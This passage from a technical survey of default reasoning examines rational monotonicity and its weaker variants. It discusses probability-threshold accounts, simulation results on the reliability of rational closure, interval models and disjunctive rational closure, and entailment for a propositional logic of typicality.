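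Their own rule uses odds. One answer is more plausible than another if it is more than t times as probable. We rule out any answer that is less plausible than some other answer, and believe that the true answer is among the rest. They illustrate the rule with two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot has shown us car keys and a driving licence. Suppose the probability is 60% that Nogot owns the Ford, 25% that Havit does and 15% that neither does, and let t be 3. "Nogot" is four times as probable as "neither", so we rule out "neither" and believe that one of them owns a Ford. Then we learn that Nogot was pretending and has no Ford. "Havit" is less than twice as probable as "neither", so we no longer believe that one of them owns a Ford. This violates rational monotonicity, because our earlier beliefs left open that Nogot had no Ford. Yet it seems the right response,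 since we believed that one of them owned a Ford mostly because of Nogot's keys.

The example has the structure of Makinson's three situations. "Nogot" is more plausible than "neither", and "Havit" is not comparable with either. Unlike the reasoner in Stalnaker's example of the composers, whose opinions are arguably incomplete, this reasoner has an exact probability for every answer. They still violate the rule, because two answers can be far enough apart in probability for us to rule one out in favor of the other, while each is too close to a third for that comparison to rule out either. So it isn't enough for a defender of the rule to insist that a rational person must have a view about every pair of situations.

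Lin and Kelly's rule keeps the six basic rules. In *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (2012), they report that the acceptance rules they recommend validate exactly Adams's logic.

The weakness of using odds is that we can believe something improbable. In Goodman and Salow's example, a deck of cards is probably fair, but there is a 10% chance that it is a trick deck containing only aces of spades. We ask whether the deck is fair and which card we will draw. The probability that the deck is fair and we draw a particular card is about 1.7%, so "trick deck" is more than five times as probable as any other answer. If t is 5, we believe that the deck is a trick deck, although it is 90% likely to be fair.

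### Adding up the probable answers

Goodman and Salow avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the answers more probable than a given one. If the total is below the threshold, we leave that answer open, and otherwise we rule it out. In the Ford example, with a threshold of 75%, "Havit" stays open because only "Nogot" is more probable, at 60%. We rule out "neither" because the two more probable answers add up to 85%. After we learn that Nogot has no Ford, "Havit" has a probability of only 62.5%, so we leave "neither" open. The result is the same as Lin and Kelly's.

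Their main example is a fair coin that someone flips until it lands heads. With a threshold of 99%, we believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, we believe only that the coin will land heads within the next seven, so we no longer rule out an eighth flip. We did not already believe that the first flip would land heads, so giving up our earlier belief also violates rational monotonicity.

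The case for giving up rational monotonicity here doesn't depend on the details of their theory. Suppose we believe that the coin will land heads within seven flips and have not ruled out that it will take all seven. If the first six flips land tails, rational monotonicity requires us to still believe that heads will come by the seventh, and so that the next flip of a fair coin will land heads. If we instead believe from the start that the first six flips won't all land tails, then we believe that heads will come within six flips, and the same problem arises after five tails. We can avoid the problem only by believing that the first flip will land heads or by setting no limit on the number of flips. Goodman and Salow make the corresponding objection to Leitgeb's theory. The infinitesimal reading also sets no limit, since a run of seven tails has a probability of 1/128, which is not infinitesimal.

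This seems a better counterexample than the one about the composers. We know all the probabilities, the belief is ordinary, and the verdict the rule requires is plainly wrong.

Goodman and Salow's account, however, satisfies And and cautious monotonicity but not Cut, so it does not support all six basic rules. Suppose we expect the coin to land heads within seven flips. If someone tells us that it did, we come to believe that it took at most six, because the first six flips account for 126/127 of the remaining probability. The account also violates Or, since Cut follows from Or and the other rules it satisfies.

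Beliefs can even reverse, depending on the question. Suppose we ask only whether the deck in the earlier example is fair, with a threshold of 85%. We believe that it is fair, and we don't rule out drawing the ace of spades. When we draw that card, the probability of a trick deck rises to just over 85%, so we now believe that the deck is not fair. The six rules forbid this kind of reversal. Goodman and Salow show that it can't happen if evidence changes the relative probability of two answers only by ruling one of them out, as it does when the question is detailed enough. But a very detailed question can leave us with no beliefs at all. If we ask for the exact sequence of 100 coin flips, every answer is equally probable, so we can't rule any out.

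### How reliable are the extra conclusions?

A rule that sometimes fails may still be worth using if it usually gives good results. Paul Thorn and Gerhard Schurz tested this with computer simulations of four systems. From weakest to strongest, these were System O, the six rules, System Z (Pearl's version of rational closure), and a system they call QC. QC treats each default as an ordinary if-then statement, so it keeps every conclusion when new information comes in.

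In the 2016 experiments, each simulated world had four yes-or-no properties, giving sixteen possible situations with randomly generated probabilities. The program picked three true defaults with probabilities of at least 90%, and each system used them to infer as many as it could of 464 possible conclusions. For a conclusion drawn from several defaults, the system predicted a minimum probability of 1 minus the sum of their chances of failure. Only the two weaker systems guarantee this minimum, called Adams's bound. In rational closure, the bound is certain to hold if each default used is at least as reliable in the case at hand as in general.

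Thorn and Schurz ran 1,000 simulations at each of seven levels of entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the situations. The maximum entropy is 4, and they consider levels below 2 unrealistically orderly. To score a conclusion, they subtracted the distance between the predicted and true probabilities from 1/3, the average distance between two random guesses. A positive score means the prediction was better than guessing. The table gives averages per simulation for four of the levels.

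| Entropy | Conclusions from the six rules | Added by rational closure (predictions too high) | Score of these additions | Added by QC (predictions too high) | Score of these additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.1 | 10.0 (8.1) | 2.37 | 3.3 (3.2) | −0.43 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 23.2 (16.0) | 4.44 | 20.9 (20.2) | −3.62 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 35.2 (24.8) | 2.6 | 43 (41.7) | −8.6 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 40.2 (29.8) | −0.7 | 53 (50.8) | −11.1 |

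The six rules alone yield very few conclusions. Rational closure adds many, and most of its predictions are too high, though often only slightly. At an entropy of 3, the predictions it adds miss the true probability by about 0.14 on average, compared with about 0.51 for those that only QC makes. In very orderly worlds, the predictions rational closure adds are worse than guessing by this measure.

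The additions from rational closure do better when scored by the value of the bets a person would make using them, with positive scores at every level of entropy. In *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems* (2013), Thorn and Schurz also compared the systems with methods that ignore the defaults, such as predicting 1/2 for everything. These methods beat QC's additional conclusions on average, but not those of rational closure. Thorn and Schurz concluded that rational closure best balances avoiding errors with drawing useful conclusions.

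This is good evidence for presuming that unmentioned details are irrelevant, at least in worlds like these. It isn't evidence for rational monotonicity itself, because QC also obeys that rule. QC never withdraws a conclusion, so it never withdraws one that the rule requires it to keep. The best and worst additions in the table therefore both come from systems that obey the rule. The difference is that QC carries defaults over to cases that the knowledge base marks as exceptions.

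In *Qualitative Probabilistic Inference with Default Inheritance*, Thorn, Eichhorn and colleagues tested another system that obeys rational monotonicity. It adds up penalties for violated defaults, so penguins can inherit wings from birds even though they don't fly. Not counting conclusions that follow by the six rules, it drew about 10% more conclusions than rational closure when the defaults had probabilities of at least 50%, and about 5% more when they had probabilities of at least 99%. The additional conclusions were riskier.

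### If typicality is not a probability

A defender of rational monotonicity can reply that "typical" does not mean "probable". A convention about bird cages or a policy of meeting on Wednesdays does not depend on probabilities, so the coin example is no reason to reject the rule there. This reply is fair, but it also gives up Lehmann and Magidor's probabilistic argument for the rule, because infinitesimal probabilities would then be as irrelevant to typicality as coins and raffles.

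The reply also doesn't address the structure of Lin and Kelly's example, which doesn't need probabilities. Suppose we judge how typical birds are by how well they fly, and count one bird as more typical than another only when the difference is clear. A strong flier is clearly more typical than a bird that can't leave the ground. A bird that manages short hops is not clearly different from either. If we know only that Tweety is one of these three, we conclude that Tweety can leave the ground. If we then learn that Tweety is not the strong flier, we can no longer conclude this, even though we had already allowed that Tweety might be the one that hops.

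To keep rational monotonicity, we would have to put the hopping bird on a level, clearly above or below one of the others. That is reasonable if typicality comes in levels, or if we adopt levels as a convention. If typicality comes in small degrees, the rule makes us draw a sharp line where we see only a gradual difference.

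## Can typicality be presumed without rational monotonicity?

Someone who rejects rational monotonicity can still accept more than the six preferential rules. Lehmann and Magidor studied two weaker rules that follow from rational monotonicity.

- Negation rationality: if a |~ b, then (a and c) |~ b or (a and not-c) |~ b.
- Disjunctive rationality: if (a or b) |~ c, then a |~ c or b |~ c.

Suppose we expect a party to be great. Peter will either come or stay away, so it would be odd to give up that expectation both on hearing that he will come and on hearing that he won't. Negation rationality forbids this. Disjunctive rationality also applies to alternatives that can both be true. If we expect a great party on hearing that Peter or Cathy will come, we must expect one on hearing that Peter will come, or on hearing that Cathy will.

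Negation rationality is the case of disjunctive rationality in which the alternatives are "a and d" and "a and not-d". Disjunctive rationality follows from rational monotonicity. Suppose (a or b) |~ c. If we don't expect a to be false given "a or b", rational monotonicity lets us keep c when we learn a, so a |~ c. If we do expect a to be false, we expect b, and cautious monotonicity lets us keep c when we learn b, so b |~ c.

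The converses fail. Makinson's three-situation model satisfies disjunctive rationality but not rational monotonicity, and the six rules do not imply even negation rationality. Lehmann and Magidor point out that circumscription sometimes violates negation rationality. Suppose parcels are normally undamaged, and we minimise damage while holding weight fixed, so that we compare only interpretations that agree about weight. We conclude that a parcel is undamaged. If we then learn that it is damaged exactly if it is heavy, it could be light and undamaged or heavy and damaged. These possibilities differ in weight, so neither is preferred to the other and we can conclude nothing about damage. The same happens if we instead learn that it is damaged exactly if it is light. One of these two statements must be true, but learning either one removes our original conclusion.

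### Do red birds still fly?

Given bird |~ fly, negation rationality yields (bird and red) |~ fly or (bird and not-red) |~ fly. If the knowledge base contains only bird |~ fly, it doesn't distinguish red birds from other birds, so a method that accepts one of these conclusions should accept both.

Booth and Varzinczak make this exact with a condition they call Negated Representation Independence. Replacing a basic proposition with its negation throughout the knowledge base and the conclusion should not change whether the conclusion follows. Replacing "red" with "not red" leaves bird |~ fly as it was, so we can conclude that red birds fly if and only if we can conclude that other birds do. Negation rationality requires at least one of these conclusions, so we get both.

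The standard example of the presumption of typicality does not need rational monotonicity, because the weakest of the three rules is enough when combined with a principle of symmetry. Rational monotonicity is not enough by itself either, since it doesn't settle whether to conclude "red birds fly" or "birds are normally not red". Symmetry is also easier to apply than Lehmann's "convincing reason", because we can check it by substitution.

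The argument fails when the knowledge base mentions the property. Suppose we add that red things are normally conspicuous. This is unrelated to flight, but exchanging "red" and "not red" now changes the knowledge base. A reasoner can then satisfy disjunctive rationality while concluding that non-red birds fly, having no view about whether red birds do, and having no expectation about a bird's colour. Lehmann's presumption still supports the conclusion that red birds fly, since being conspicuous is no reason to think red birds atypical. To reach this conclusion without rational monotonicity, we need a construction that does more than preserve symmetry.

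### Intervals instead of levels

In a 1994 handbook chapter, Makinson considered rational monotonicity too strong and briefly advocated disjunctive rationality instead. According to Booth and Varzinczak, the debate did not catch on until Rott revived it in 2014. Rott was studying belief contraction, in which we give up a belief without adding a new one, under imperfect discrimination, where we can see only large differences.

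An interval model represents this by giving each situation a lowest and a highest level. One situation is more typical than another only if its highest level is below the other's lowest level. If their intervals overlap, neither is more typical. As before, the most typical situations determine what we conclude. A ranked model is the special case in which each situation's lowest level equals its highest.

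The three birds differ in how well they fly. We can give the strong flier the interval 0–0, the bird that manages short hops 0–1, and the bird that can't leave the ground 1–1. The strong flier is more typical than the grounded bird, and the hopping bird's interval overlaps with both of theirs.

Intervals can also represent our beliefs about a coin that someone flips until it lands heads. Suppose we rule out an outcome when another is more than 100 times as probable. The first flip is 128 times as likely as the eighth to be the one that lands heads, but only 64 times as likely as the seventh, so we believe that heads will come within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, we believe that heads will come within the next seven. We get the same beliefs by giving "heads on flip n" the interval from n to n + 6. These beliefs violate rational monotonicity but obey disjunctive rationality. The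 same is true of the odds rule that Lin and Kelly proposed, if it uses one threshold for all comparisons, because we can measure improbability on a logarithmic scale and give every answer an interval of the same length.

In any interval model, if x is more typical than y, and z is more typical than w, then x is more typical than w or z is more typical than y. This is because whichever of x and z has its highest level lower down lies wholly below both y and w. If their highest levels are equal, both x and z do. This interval condition explains why disjunctive rationality holds. Suppose that (a or b) |~ c holds but neither a |~ c nor b |~ c does.

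1. Then c is false in one of the most typical a-situations, s, and in one of the most typical b-situations, t.
2. Neither s nor t is among the most typical situations where a or b is true, since c is true in all of those. So some such situation s′ is more typical than s, and some such situation t′ is more typical than t.
3. No a-situation is more typical than s, so s′ is a b-situation. In the same way, t′ is an a-situation.
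4. By the interval condition, s′ is more typical than t or t′ is more typical than s. The first is impossible because no b-situation is more typical than t, and the second because no a-situation is more typical than s.

Booth and Varzinczak also prove the converse for finite languages, so in these languages a preferential relation obeys disjunctive rationality exactly when some interval model yields it. For the main step, suppose again that x is more typical than y and z is more typical than w. A reasoner told only that one of the four is the case concludes, by Or and And, that it is neither y nor w. By disjunctive rationality, the reasoner must draw the same conclusion from "x or w" alone or from "z or y" alone. In the first case x is more typical than w, and in the second z is more typical than y.

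This theorem is a variant of one that Michael Freund published in 1993. Freund's condition on the order is, roughly, that for any two a-situations that are not among the most typical, some a-situation is more typical than both. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) extends Rott's work from giving up beliefs to revising them.

The last step of the proof splits the four situations into two mutually exclusive halves, so negation rationality would have been enough. The two weaker rules therefore differ only in models where the same complete description of the world occurs at several places in the order. Lehmann and Magidor's example of a relation that obeys negation rationality but not the other rule has this feature.

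Stalnaker's composer example is harder to accommodate than the coin example. After hearing that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, we still conclude that Satie is French. Satie either shares their nationality or does not, so negation rationality requires us to keep the conclusion in at least one of these cases.

- If Satie shares their nationality, we were wrong only about Verdi, or about both Bizet and Satie. Stalnaker suspends judgement here.
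- If he does not, we were wrong only about Bizet, or about both Verdi and Satie. Negation rationality therefore requires Stalnaker to conclude that Satie is French.

The two choices have the same form, with Verdi and Bizet exchanged. We can treat them differently if we are surer about Verdi than about Bizet. But if we have no idea which belief is more secure, we have the same reason to suspend judgement in both cases, and then we violate even negation rationality. Disjunctive rationality thus suits people who can see only large differences in typicality, but not people who have no basis for comparison. Anyone who rejects rational monotonicity because of the latter should reject the weaker rules too.

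Philosophers working on conditionals have also looked for intermediate rules. Raidl (2025), in *Between Burgess and Lewis*, argues that rational monotonicity gives too much monotonicity and cautious monotonicity too little. Two other conditions, which together are still weaker than rational monotonicity, yield three logics in between. Berntson (2021), in *Near Closeness and Conditionals*, proposes another intermediate logic, in which a conditional depends on the worlds nearly closest to ours as well as the closest. The coin example is similar in that we keep open every outcome that is nearly as likely as the most likely one.

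### Choosing an interval model

Moving to interval models does not by itself yield more conclusions than the six rules do. Every ranked model is an interval model, so whatever holds in all interval models of a knowledge base also holds in all its ranked models, and what holds in all its ranked models is only the preferential closure. To get more conclusions, we have to choose one model, as we do with rational monotonicity.

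There may be no unique smallest relation to choose. In Booth and Varzinczak's example, people who wear a mask normally keep their distance from others, and so do people who do not wear one. Within each group, someone who keeps their distance is more typical than someone who stands close. By the interval condition, we must then add one of two further comparisons:

- a masked person who keeps their distance is more typical than an unmasked person who stands close;
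- an unmasked person who keeps their distance is more typical than a masked person who stands close.

Each choice gives a smallest disjunctive relation. Nothing favours one over the other, so Booth and Varzinczak think it right to include both comparisons, which gives the same result as rational closure.

Their general construction, the *disjunctive rational closure*, starts from the levels of rational closure and lets situations extend upwards from there.

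1. Use each situation's level in rational closure as its lowest level. Situations that rational closure excludes stay excluded.
2. For each default a |~ b in the knowledge base, find the a-situations on the lowest level that contains any. These are the situations that are typical for the default.
3. Find the lowest level on which a is true and b is false. The highest level of a situation that is typical for the default must be below this. If a situation is typical for several defaults, use the strictest limit.
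4. If a situation is typical for no default, or if the defaults it is typical for have no possible exceptions, extend it to the highest level in use.

Suppose birds normally fly, penguins normally do not, and every penguin is a bird. Rational closure assigns the situations it allows to levels 0, 1 and 2.

| Situation | Lowest level | Default it is typical for | Exceptions to that default start at | Interval |
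|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a bird, flies or not | 0 | None | – | 0–2 |
| Other bird, flies | 0 | Birds fly | 1 | 0–0 |
| Other bird, does not fly | 1 | None | – | 1–2 |
| Penguin, does not fly | 1 | Penguins do not fly | 2 | 1–1 |
| Penguin, flies | 2 | None | – | 2–2 |

The flying non-penguin bird lies wholly below every non-flying bird and every penguin, so birds normally fly and are normally not penguins. The non-flying penguin lies below the flying penguin, so penguins normally do not fly.

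The intervals of the injured bird and the flying penguin overlap at level 2, so someone told only that Tweety is one or the other draws no conclusion, whereas in rational closure they would.

The construction still respects the presumption of typicality for defaults in the knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base contains a |~ b, and rational closure does not lead us to expect that c is false given a. Then c is true in some situation that is typical for a |~ b. Step 3 keeps that situation's whole interval below every situation in which a is true and b is false. The situation is therefore more typical than every exception in which c is true, so (a and c) |~ b holds. This covers the red birds even when the knowledge base also contains the default that red things are conspicuous, which the argument from symmetry could not handle.

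Lehmann's presumption, as he first stated it, therefore does not require rational monotonicity if we apply it only to explicitly given defaults. Rational monotonicity makes a difference when we apply the presumption to derived assertions, such as the expectation that a thing either is not a bird or flies. In the disjunctive rational closure, we may give up this expectation on learning that the thing does not fly, instead of inferring that it is not a bird.

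The construction goes through every situation, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of basic propositions, even if we already have the rational closure. Booth and Varzinczak conjecture that a method that ranks the defaults could match the running time of the usual algorithms for rational closure. They also note that the construction could start from any other ranked model of the knowledge base, such as that of the lexicographic closure.

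### Conditions that cannot all hold

Booth and Varzinczak judge methods by a list of postulates. The table compares rational closure, disjunctive rational closure, and a variant that returns the preferential closure whenever that closure already satisfies disjunctive rationality.

| Postulate | Meaning | Rational closure | Disjunctive rational closure | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Keep every assertion in the knowledge base | Yes | Yes | Yes |
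| D-Rationality | Obey the six rules and disjunctive rationality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infra-Rationality | Conclude nothing that rational closure does not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negated Representation Independence | Conclusions survive exchanging a proposition with its negation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation Independence | Conclusions survive every substitution for basic propositions | No | No | No |
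| Vacuity | Return the preferential closure if it is disjunctive | No | No | Yes |
| Cautious Monotonicity (for knowledge bases) | Writing down a conclusion removes no others | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cut (for knowledge bases) | Writing down a conclusion adds no others | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge-based Monotonicity | Conclusions survive learning that some default applies | No | Yes | Yes |

Their first impossibility result is that no method satisfies Inclusion, Infra-Rationality and Representation Independence together. In the example of the alarm and the rain, a substitution turned a conclusion of rational closure into one that rational closure excludes. A method cannot avoid this by omitting the conclusion that the alarm is normally silent when it rains. Replacing "it is raining" with a logical truth leaves the knowledge base unchanged and turns that conclusion into "the alarm is normally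 silent", which Inclusion requires. Representation Independence then requires the conclusion about rain too.

This result does not favour any of the three methods. The preferential closure satisfies Inclusion and Infra-Rationality, so it too must fail Representation Independence, despite being more cautious. Rational closure and the disjunctive rational closure both satisfy a restricted version of Representation Independence, which covers every substitution that only permutes the situations.

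The second result is that no method can satisfy both Vacuity and Cautious Monotonicity for knowledge bases if it also satisfies Inclusion, D-Rationality, Negated Representation Independence and the requirement that replacing formulas with logical equivalents changes nothing. The proof uses the example about masks.

1. Disjunctive rationality requires at least one of the two further comparisons. Exchanging "masked" and "unmasked" leaves the knowledge base unchanged, so we must accept both.
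2. Add an assertion that expresses the first comparison. We had already concluded this, so by Cautious Monotonicity we must still accept the second.
3. The preferential closure of the enlarged knowledge base already obeys disjunctive rationality, and it lacks the second comparison. Vacuity requires us to accept only that closure, so we must give the second comparison up.

Booth and Varzinczak leave the choice between Vacuity and Cautious Monotonicity to the system's designer. Giving up Vacuity seems better. Vacuity expresses a general preference for adding nothing, whereas without Cautious Monotonicity, we can lose a conclusion merely by writing down another that we already accepted.

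### Are things that do not fly normally not birds?

Rational closure and disjunctive rational closure both let us infer from bird |~ fly that red birds fly, but only rational closure yields not-fly |~ not-bird. Rational closure puts birds that do not fly on level 1 and everything else on level 0. The most typical things that do not fly are then on level 0, and none of them is a bird. In the disjunctive rational closure, things that are not birds have the interval 0–1. This overlaps with the interval for birds that do not fly, so we cannot infer not-fly |~ not-bird.

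Besides objecting that the default compares birds only with other birds, Booth and Varzinczak appeal to Knowledge-based Monotonicity, the postulate that a conclusion should still hold after we learn that at least one antecedent in the knowledge base is true. Because the only antecedent here is "bird", accepting not-fly |~ not-bird would require us to accept (not-fly and bird) |~ not-bird, which would rule out flightless birds altogether.

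A defender of rational closure can reject the postulate. Someone who concludes that a thing is not a bird and then learns that it is one has learned something unexpected, and default conclusions are supposed to be withdrawn in such cases. The postulate in effect forbids us to conclude by default that none of the knowledge base applies to a case, unless we rule out altogether that any of it does. But this default conclusion is sometimes reasonable. If the alarm normally sounds during a break-in and the alarm is silent, most people would infer that there is no break-in.

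However, that inference relies on our knowledge that break-ins are rare. In an aviary with 95 birds that fly, four that do not, and a tortoise, about 96% of the birds fly, but four of the five animals that do not fly are birds. Whether we can safely reverse a default depends on how common the other cases are, and the default contains no information about that. If we record this rarity by adding to the knowledge base that there is normally no break-in, the disjunctive rational closure also lets us infer from a silent alarm that there is none.

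The weak point of this defence is that Cut fails. The six rules let us derive from bird |~ fly that, normally, a thing either is not a bird or flies. If we add this as a second default, every situation on level 0 is typical for it, so their intervals all shrink to 0–0. The disjunctive rational closure then contains the disputed conclusion, not-fly |~ not-bird, even though the added default already followed from the first. In *Conditional Inference under Disjunctive Rationality*, Booth and Varzinczak had conjectured that Cut would still hold when the new default has the same antecedent as an existing one, but they later found a counterexample. They accept that defaults in the knowledge base carry more weight than derived ones. But then their objection to rational closure depends both on what "birds fly" implies and on how someone wrote the knowledge base.

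Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024) instead defend contraposition as a general rule in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*. In 1991, Freund, Lehmann and Paul Morris had used this same inference about birds as a reason to reject the rule. Rational closure contains that inference's conclusion but does not obey contraposition in general. For example, under rational closure, the usual defaults imply that birds are normally not penguins, but not that penguins are normally not birds.

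Crupi and colleagues doubt that the example refutes the rule. They think that, on some plausible reading of "typically", things that do not fly are typically not birds. They also doubt that default reasoning is about typicality. On their view, the premise of a default inference is a reason for the conclusion and is incompatible, in a loose sense, with the conclusion being false. Incompatibility is symmetric, so the falsity of the conclusion should also count against the premise. If "Sophie is French" supports "Sophie can read French", then "Sophie cannot read French" supports "Sophie is not French".

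The price is right weakening, one of the six rules. Together with contraposition, it restores monotonicity in full:

1. Suppose a |~ b. By contraposition, not-b |~ not-a.
2. By right weakening, not-b |~ (not-a or not-c).
3. By contraposition again, (a and c) |~ b.

Crupi and colleagues give up right weakening because a reason for b may not be a reason for the weaker claim "b or c". They compare this to a dispute between the philosophers Carl Hempel and Rudolf Carnap. Hempel held that evidence for a claim is evidence for everything that follows from it. Carnap distinguished how probable the evidence makes a claim from how much it raises the claim's probability, and that increase can be smaller for a weaker claim. Crupi and colleagues must also give up Cut, the rule for chaining default conclusions, if whatever follows logically also follows by default, because Cut and contraposition would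 then also imply monotonicity.

They prove that adding the rules at issue here (cautious monotonicity, disjunctive rationality and rational monotonicity) together to their logic does not restore full monotonicity, even with contraposition. Disjunctive rationality becomes equivalent to a mirror-image rule: if a |~ (b and c), then a |~ b or a |~ c. Right weakening makes this rule trivial, since both a |~ b and a |~ c follow.

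Typicality, though, requires right weakening. If it is rainy and windy in all the most typical a-situations, then it is rainy in all of them. So a reasoner who concludes what is true in the most typical situations can't adopt contraposition as a rule without also accepting monotonicity. The argument about reasons supports a different relation from the one Lehmann and his colleagues studied, and it does not show that "birds fly" makes birds atypical among things that stay on the ground.

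## Does the presumption still give one answer in richer languages?

Every knowledge base so far has been a list of conditional assertions, and each finite list has a single lowest ranked model. People also hold defaults that such a list cannot express. For example, a visitor to a foreign country may know that either drivers there normally keep left or drivers there normally keep right, without knowing which.

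If we only care which side a driver keeps to, there are two situations. If both are on level 0, neither side is normal and the visitor's assertion is false. One of the situations must move up to level 1, and it can be either one. This gives two ranked models, and neither places every situation at least as low as the other does. We cannot combine them by giving each situation its lowest level from the two models, because that puts both situations back on level 0.

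Paterson-Jones, Casini and Meyer use an example of this form in *A Boolean Extension of KLM-style Conditional Reasoning*. They study a language that can deny conditional assertions and join them with "and" and "or". They take from Booth and Paris the result that the presumption still gives one answer if the language adds only denial. To see why, suppose that a consistent knowledge base denies a |~ b, and combine its ranked models by giving each situation the lowest level it has in any of them.

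1. Let n be the lowest level that now contains an a-situation. Some ranked model M of the knowledge base has an a-situation on level n, and M has none lower.
2. Since a |~ b fails in M, b is false in one of the a-situations that M puts on level n.
3. That situation is also on level n in the combined arrangement, so a |~ b fails there too.

The argument does not work for "or", because two models can make a disjunction true in different ways, and combining the models can make both halves of it false.

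The visitor could accept only what holds in both of the lowest models. The simple conditional assertions that hold in both are those that would hold if all situations were ranked equally, so the visitor would not violate rational monotonicity. But any ranked model that makes the disjunction true also determines the side. If the visitor's conclusions must be exactly what holds in one ranked model, the visitor must pick a side.

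Paterson-Jones and colleagues prove a more general result about methods that always choose one ranked model. If such a method's conclusions include everything that holds in all ranked models of the knowledge base, and adding its conclusions to the knowledge base never changes them, then the method must work as if it were selecting the first model that fits the knowledge base from a fixed ordering of all possible ranked models. That ordering has to place a left-driving model either before or after its right-driving counterpart, and nothing the visitor knows favours either order.

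### An operator for typicality

Propositional typicality logic extends ordinary propositional logic with a symbol, •, for typicality. The sentence •bird is true in a situation if Tweety is a bird in that situation but not in any more typical one. We can then write bird |~ fly as •bird → fly, where the arrow is the "if" of ordinary logic. A ranked model satisfies a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation the model does not exclude.

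The symbol can appear anywhere in a sentence. For example, ostrich → not •bird means that ostriches are not typical birds, and •penguin → •bird means that typical penguins are typical birds. If we know only that penguins are birds and that typical birds fly, the presumption of typicality supports •penguin → •bird, from which it follows that typical penguins fly. If we then learn that they do not, we should conclude instead that no penguin is a typical bird.

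The logic can also require situations to tie. If a knowledge base contains •bird as a standalone sentence, Tweety must be a bird in every remaining situation, and all of those situations must be on the same level. No list of simple conditional assertions can require this. Any such assertion that holds when all the situations tie still holds after we separate them into levels, because separating them only removes some from among the most typical.

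Yet the logic cannot express what the visitor knows about driving. Let ⊤ be a statement that is always true, so that •⊤ picks out level 0. We evaluate the obvious translation, "(•⊤ → left) or (•⊤ → right)", separately in each situation. Every driver keeps left or right, so the sentence is true in every situation and gives no information about what is normal.

### Demands that conflict

In *On the Entailment Problem for a Logic of Typicality* (2015), Booth, Casini and colleagues asked what a knowledge base in this logic should entail. They listed demands that each seem reasonable and revised the list in 2019. A sentence is *guaranteed* if it holds in every ranked model of the knowledge base. The 2019 demands are as follows.

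- **Inclusion:** we conclude everything in the knowledge base.
- **Cumulativity:** adding some of our conclusions to the knowledge base changes nothing.
- **Ampliativeness:** we conclude everything that is guaranteed.
- **Defeasibility:** adding information sometimes removes a conclusion.
- **Conditional Rationality:** the simple conditional assertions we conclude form a rational relation.
- **Single Model:** some ranked model satisfies exactly the sentences we conclude.
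- **Respect for rational closure:** if the knowledge base contains only simple conditional assertions, we conclude the same ones as rational closure.
- **Strict Entailment:** we conclude a sentence without • exactly when it is guaranteed.
- **Conditional Strict Entailment:** Strict Entailment holds at least for knowledge bases of simple conditional assertions.
- **Typical Entailment:** for any a without •, we conclude •⊤ → a exactly when it is guaranteed.

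The argument for Strict Entailment is that a claim that doesn't mention typicality should not depend on a presumption, even though defaults may be added or withdrawn. Typical Entailment similarly limits what we expect about a case we know nothing about.

The 2015 paper proved that no method can satisfy Inclusion, Single Model, Strict Entailment and Typical Entailment together. In 2019, Booth and colleagues replaced Single Model with the weaker condition of Conditional Rationality, and used Cumulativity and Ampliativeness to complete the proof. The later version shows that rational monotonicity itself is part of the conflict.

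Their knowledge base has two sentences, which we can read as describing a shop. The shop is normally open (•⊤ → open), and the typical situations in which it is closed are typical holidays (•closed → •holiday).

1. By Strict Entailment, we may not conclude that the shop is always open. One ranked model has an open shop on an ordinary day on level 0 and a closed shop on a holiday on level 1.
2. By Typical Entailment, we may not conclude that it is normally not a holiday. Another ranked model puts the open shop on level 0 both on holidays and on ordinary days, and excludes closed shops.
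3. By Inclusion, we conclude that the shop is normally open. Since we don't expect it not to be a holiday, rational monotonicity makes us conclude that the shop is normally open on holidays.
4. Typical closures are typical holidays, and on typical holidays the shop is open. So in any typical situation where the shop is closed, it is also open. This is impossible, so the shop is never closed, which contradicts step 1.

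The fourth step needs Cumulativity and Ampliativeness, which together ensure that we accept whatever our conclusions guarantee.

Steps 1 and 2 rely on different models. No ranked model of this knowledge base both lets the shop close and puts a holiday on level 0. If a holiday were on level 0, all typical holidays would be on that level, and so would the typical closures, but the shop is open in every situation there. The proof therefore treats "we do not conclude that it is normally not a holiday" as if it meant that a holiday could be typical even if the shop sometimes closes. Rational monotonicity has the same weakness when a reasoner has no view.

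### Which lowest models should count?

If we push every situation in the shop example as low as possible, we get two lowest models.

| Situation | Shop never closes | Shop can close |
|---|---|---|
| Open on an ordinary day | 0 | 0 |
| Open on a holiday | 0 | 1 |
| Closed on a holiday | Excluded | 1 |
| Closed on an ordinary day | Excluded | 2 |

An open shop on a holiday can move down to level 0 only if we exclude every closure. Booth and colleagues define three forms of entailment, which treat such cases differently.

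*LM-entailment*, named after Lehmann and Magidor, compares models level by level, starting from level 0. At the first level where two models differ, one model is preferred if its level contains everything on the other's level and more. For simple conditional assertions, LM-entailment selects the same model as comparing situations one by one. Here it selects the model in which the shop never closes.

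An algorithm finds the winning model by starting with all situations on level 0 and repeatedly raising those in which some sentence of the knowledge base is false. When another round of raising makes no more situations acceptable, the algorithm excludes those that are still unacceptable. In the shop example, the closures rise to level 1 but remain unacceptable because the typical holidays are still on level 0. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. It always finds a single winning model, so LM-entailment satisfies rational monotonicity and every other demand on the list except Strict Entailment.

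*PT-entailment*, named after the presumption of typicality, keeps all the lowest models and accepts only what holds in all of them. In the shop example, we conclude that the shop is normally open, but not that it is open on a holiday, even though we have no expectation about holidays. This violates rational monotonicity. PT-entailment satisfies all the demands, including Strict Entailment, except Conditional Rationality and Single Model.

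The 2019 paper adds *PT′-entailment*, which considers only those lowest models whose set of possible situations is as large as it can be. In the shop example, this leaves only the model in which the shop can close. We then conclude that it is normally not a holiday, and draw no conclusion about whether the shop opens on holidays. This violates Typical Entailment, and in other cases PT′-entailment also violates Conditional Rationality and Single Model.

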